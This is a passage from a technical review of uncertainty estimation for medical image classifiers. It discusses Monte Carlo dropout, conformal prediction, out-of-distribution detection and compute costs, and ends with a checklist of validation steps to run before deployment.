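Gharoun and colleagues use similar calibration images to separate predictions that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. Their method calibrates the first group as usual and pushes the confidence of the second towards the lowest possible value. On two sets of small photographs, this reduced the number of confidently wrong predictions. The method suits flagging doubtful predictions better than weighing the consequences of errors, because it deliberately lowers some probabilities below what the data support.

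Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In a simple version, the user gives each of 99 held-out cases a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. To cover 90% of new cases, the user sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new case includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives three diseases probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the set contains the first two. A hospital might refer any case whose set doesn't have exactly one label.

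This works even if dropout approximates the posterior very poorly, though the sets become larger. It requires exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new one must be equally probable in any order, as they are when all are random draws from the same population. A new camera or a different hospital breaks this assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* raises this problem for eye screening, where earlier work had reported that a network performed much worse when moved between datasets.

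Conformal sets can still help when exchangeability fails, but without the coverage guarantee. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* tested a lymphoma classifier on 789 samples from another source. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that data from the two sources had the same distribution (p = 0.017). The classifier got 129 samples wrong, and the conformal version flagged 112 of them as uncertain. This is encouraging, but the amount of work saved depends on how many correct predictions it also flagged.

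Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over all cases. A 90% guarantee allows 94% coverage on the easy nine tenths of patients and 54% on the rest. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the cases that the system handles alone. If 80 of 100 prediction sets contain one label, then at 90% coverage all ten misses can fall among those 80, an error rate of 12.5%.

Pooling several dropout networks addresses the problem that the masks of one network are too alike. It helped in the one-dimensional gap tests of the previous section, and it raised the AUC slightly at every referral rate on the US eye images. With 70% of the Indian images referred, however, the pooled AUC was 62.3, compared with 65.3 for a single dropout network. Networks trained on the same photographs can all make the same mistakes on images from a new camera, so pooling them does not guarantee an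 improvement.

A separate detector can screen out inputs unlike the training data before anyone relies on the spread. Leibig and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the 512 features from the disease classifier's last hidden layer. The autoencoder reconstructed the everyday photographs much worse than the retinal images, so a threshold on the reconstruction error could catch the photographs. Choosing the threshold on held-out data can set the rate of false alarms on familiar images, but it can't bound the rate of missed alarms, since an unfamiliar image may happen to produce ordinary features.

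### When compute is scarce

The practical argument for MC dropout is that it gives some information about uncertainty for very little extra work. Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, used it in networks that stand in for slow simulations of buildings in earthquakes and strong winds. They note that dropout adds almost no computation to training, whereas the bootstrap requires training on many versions of the dataset. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, also chose dropout over ensembles and other methods because it could be added to an existing network with almost no extra work.

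Dropout adds computation at prediction time instead. In the genetic disease study, the uncertainty estimates settled only after 50 to 100 passes, and prediction took about 121 times as much computation as it did without the estimates. Whether this matters depends on how many predictions the user makes. Suppose training one network takes 100 GPU-hours and a pass takes a hundredth of a second. An ensemble of five needs 400 more GPU-hours of training, but each prediction takes five passes instead of fifty. Dropout then uses less computation in total up to about 3.2 million predictions. A hospital that screens 20,000 patients a year will never make that many. The delay is also too short to matter there, since Leibig and colleagues' study reports 200 milliseconds per image and a referral takes days.

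The estimates can also be good enough for choosing where to run the next slow simulation. Atila and Spence (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, predicted the movements of a 37-storey steel frame in an earthquake and found that the predictive variance was consistently correlated with the actual error. That variance includes a noise variance that their networks learned to predict, so the correlation isn't evidence for the dropout part alone. An engineer who only wants to know which predictions to check with a full simulation may need only the total variance, and a mistake adds some computing time.

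The argument for Monte Carlo dropout is much weaker when a missed warning can injure someone and the inputs are likely to change. The money saved on training could pay for a separate detector or for labelled data from where the model is used, and either would probably improve safety more than additional dropout passes.

### Checks before use

Most of the failures in these studies would have shown up in tests that take far less work than training the network:

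1. **Split the data properly.** All images of one patient, and all near-duplicates, belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. The brain tumour study grouped images by a fingerprint of their appearance for this reason, because splitting scans slice by slice can inflate the accuracy enough to reverse a study's conclusions.
2. **Compare with the free alternative.** Rank the test cases by the confidence of one ordinary pass, and by the dropout spread, at the number of reviews the staff can actually do. If the results are the same, the extra passes are not worth their cost.
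3. **Vary the settings.** Repeat the ranking with other dropout rates and with dropout in more layers. Also check that the spread shrinks with more training data. If the order of the cases depends heavily on the rate, there needs to be a better reason for the chosen value than accuracy.
4. **Repeat the passes.** Score the same cases again with new masks and count how many move across the threshold. If many do, use more passes.
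5. **Check the probabilities near the threshold.** With the costs used above, the important cases are those with an estimated error probability just below 5%. If none of 59 such cases is wrong, one can be 95% confident that their true error rate is below 5%. If one is wrong, it takes 93 cases.
6. **Test on data from the place of use.** Band and colleagues' problem with the Indian images would have been visible in a plot of performance against the share of cases referred, which should rise. A few hundred labelled cases from the new clinic are enough to see a drop as large as theirs.
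7. **Feed it the wrong inputs on purpose.** For an eye-screening system these could be blurred images, a photograph of a different organ, or a picture taken with the lens cap on. If the spread doesn't rise, the system needs a separate detector.
8. **Run it alongside the staff first.** During the trial, doctors should also review a random sample of the cases that the network would have accepted. Otherwise nobody will find its confident mistakes, because the only cases anyone looks at will be those it was uncertain about.
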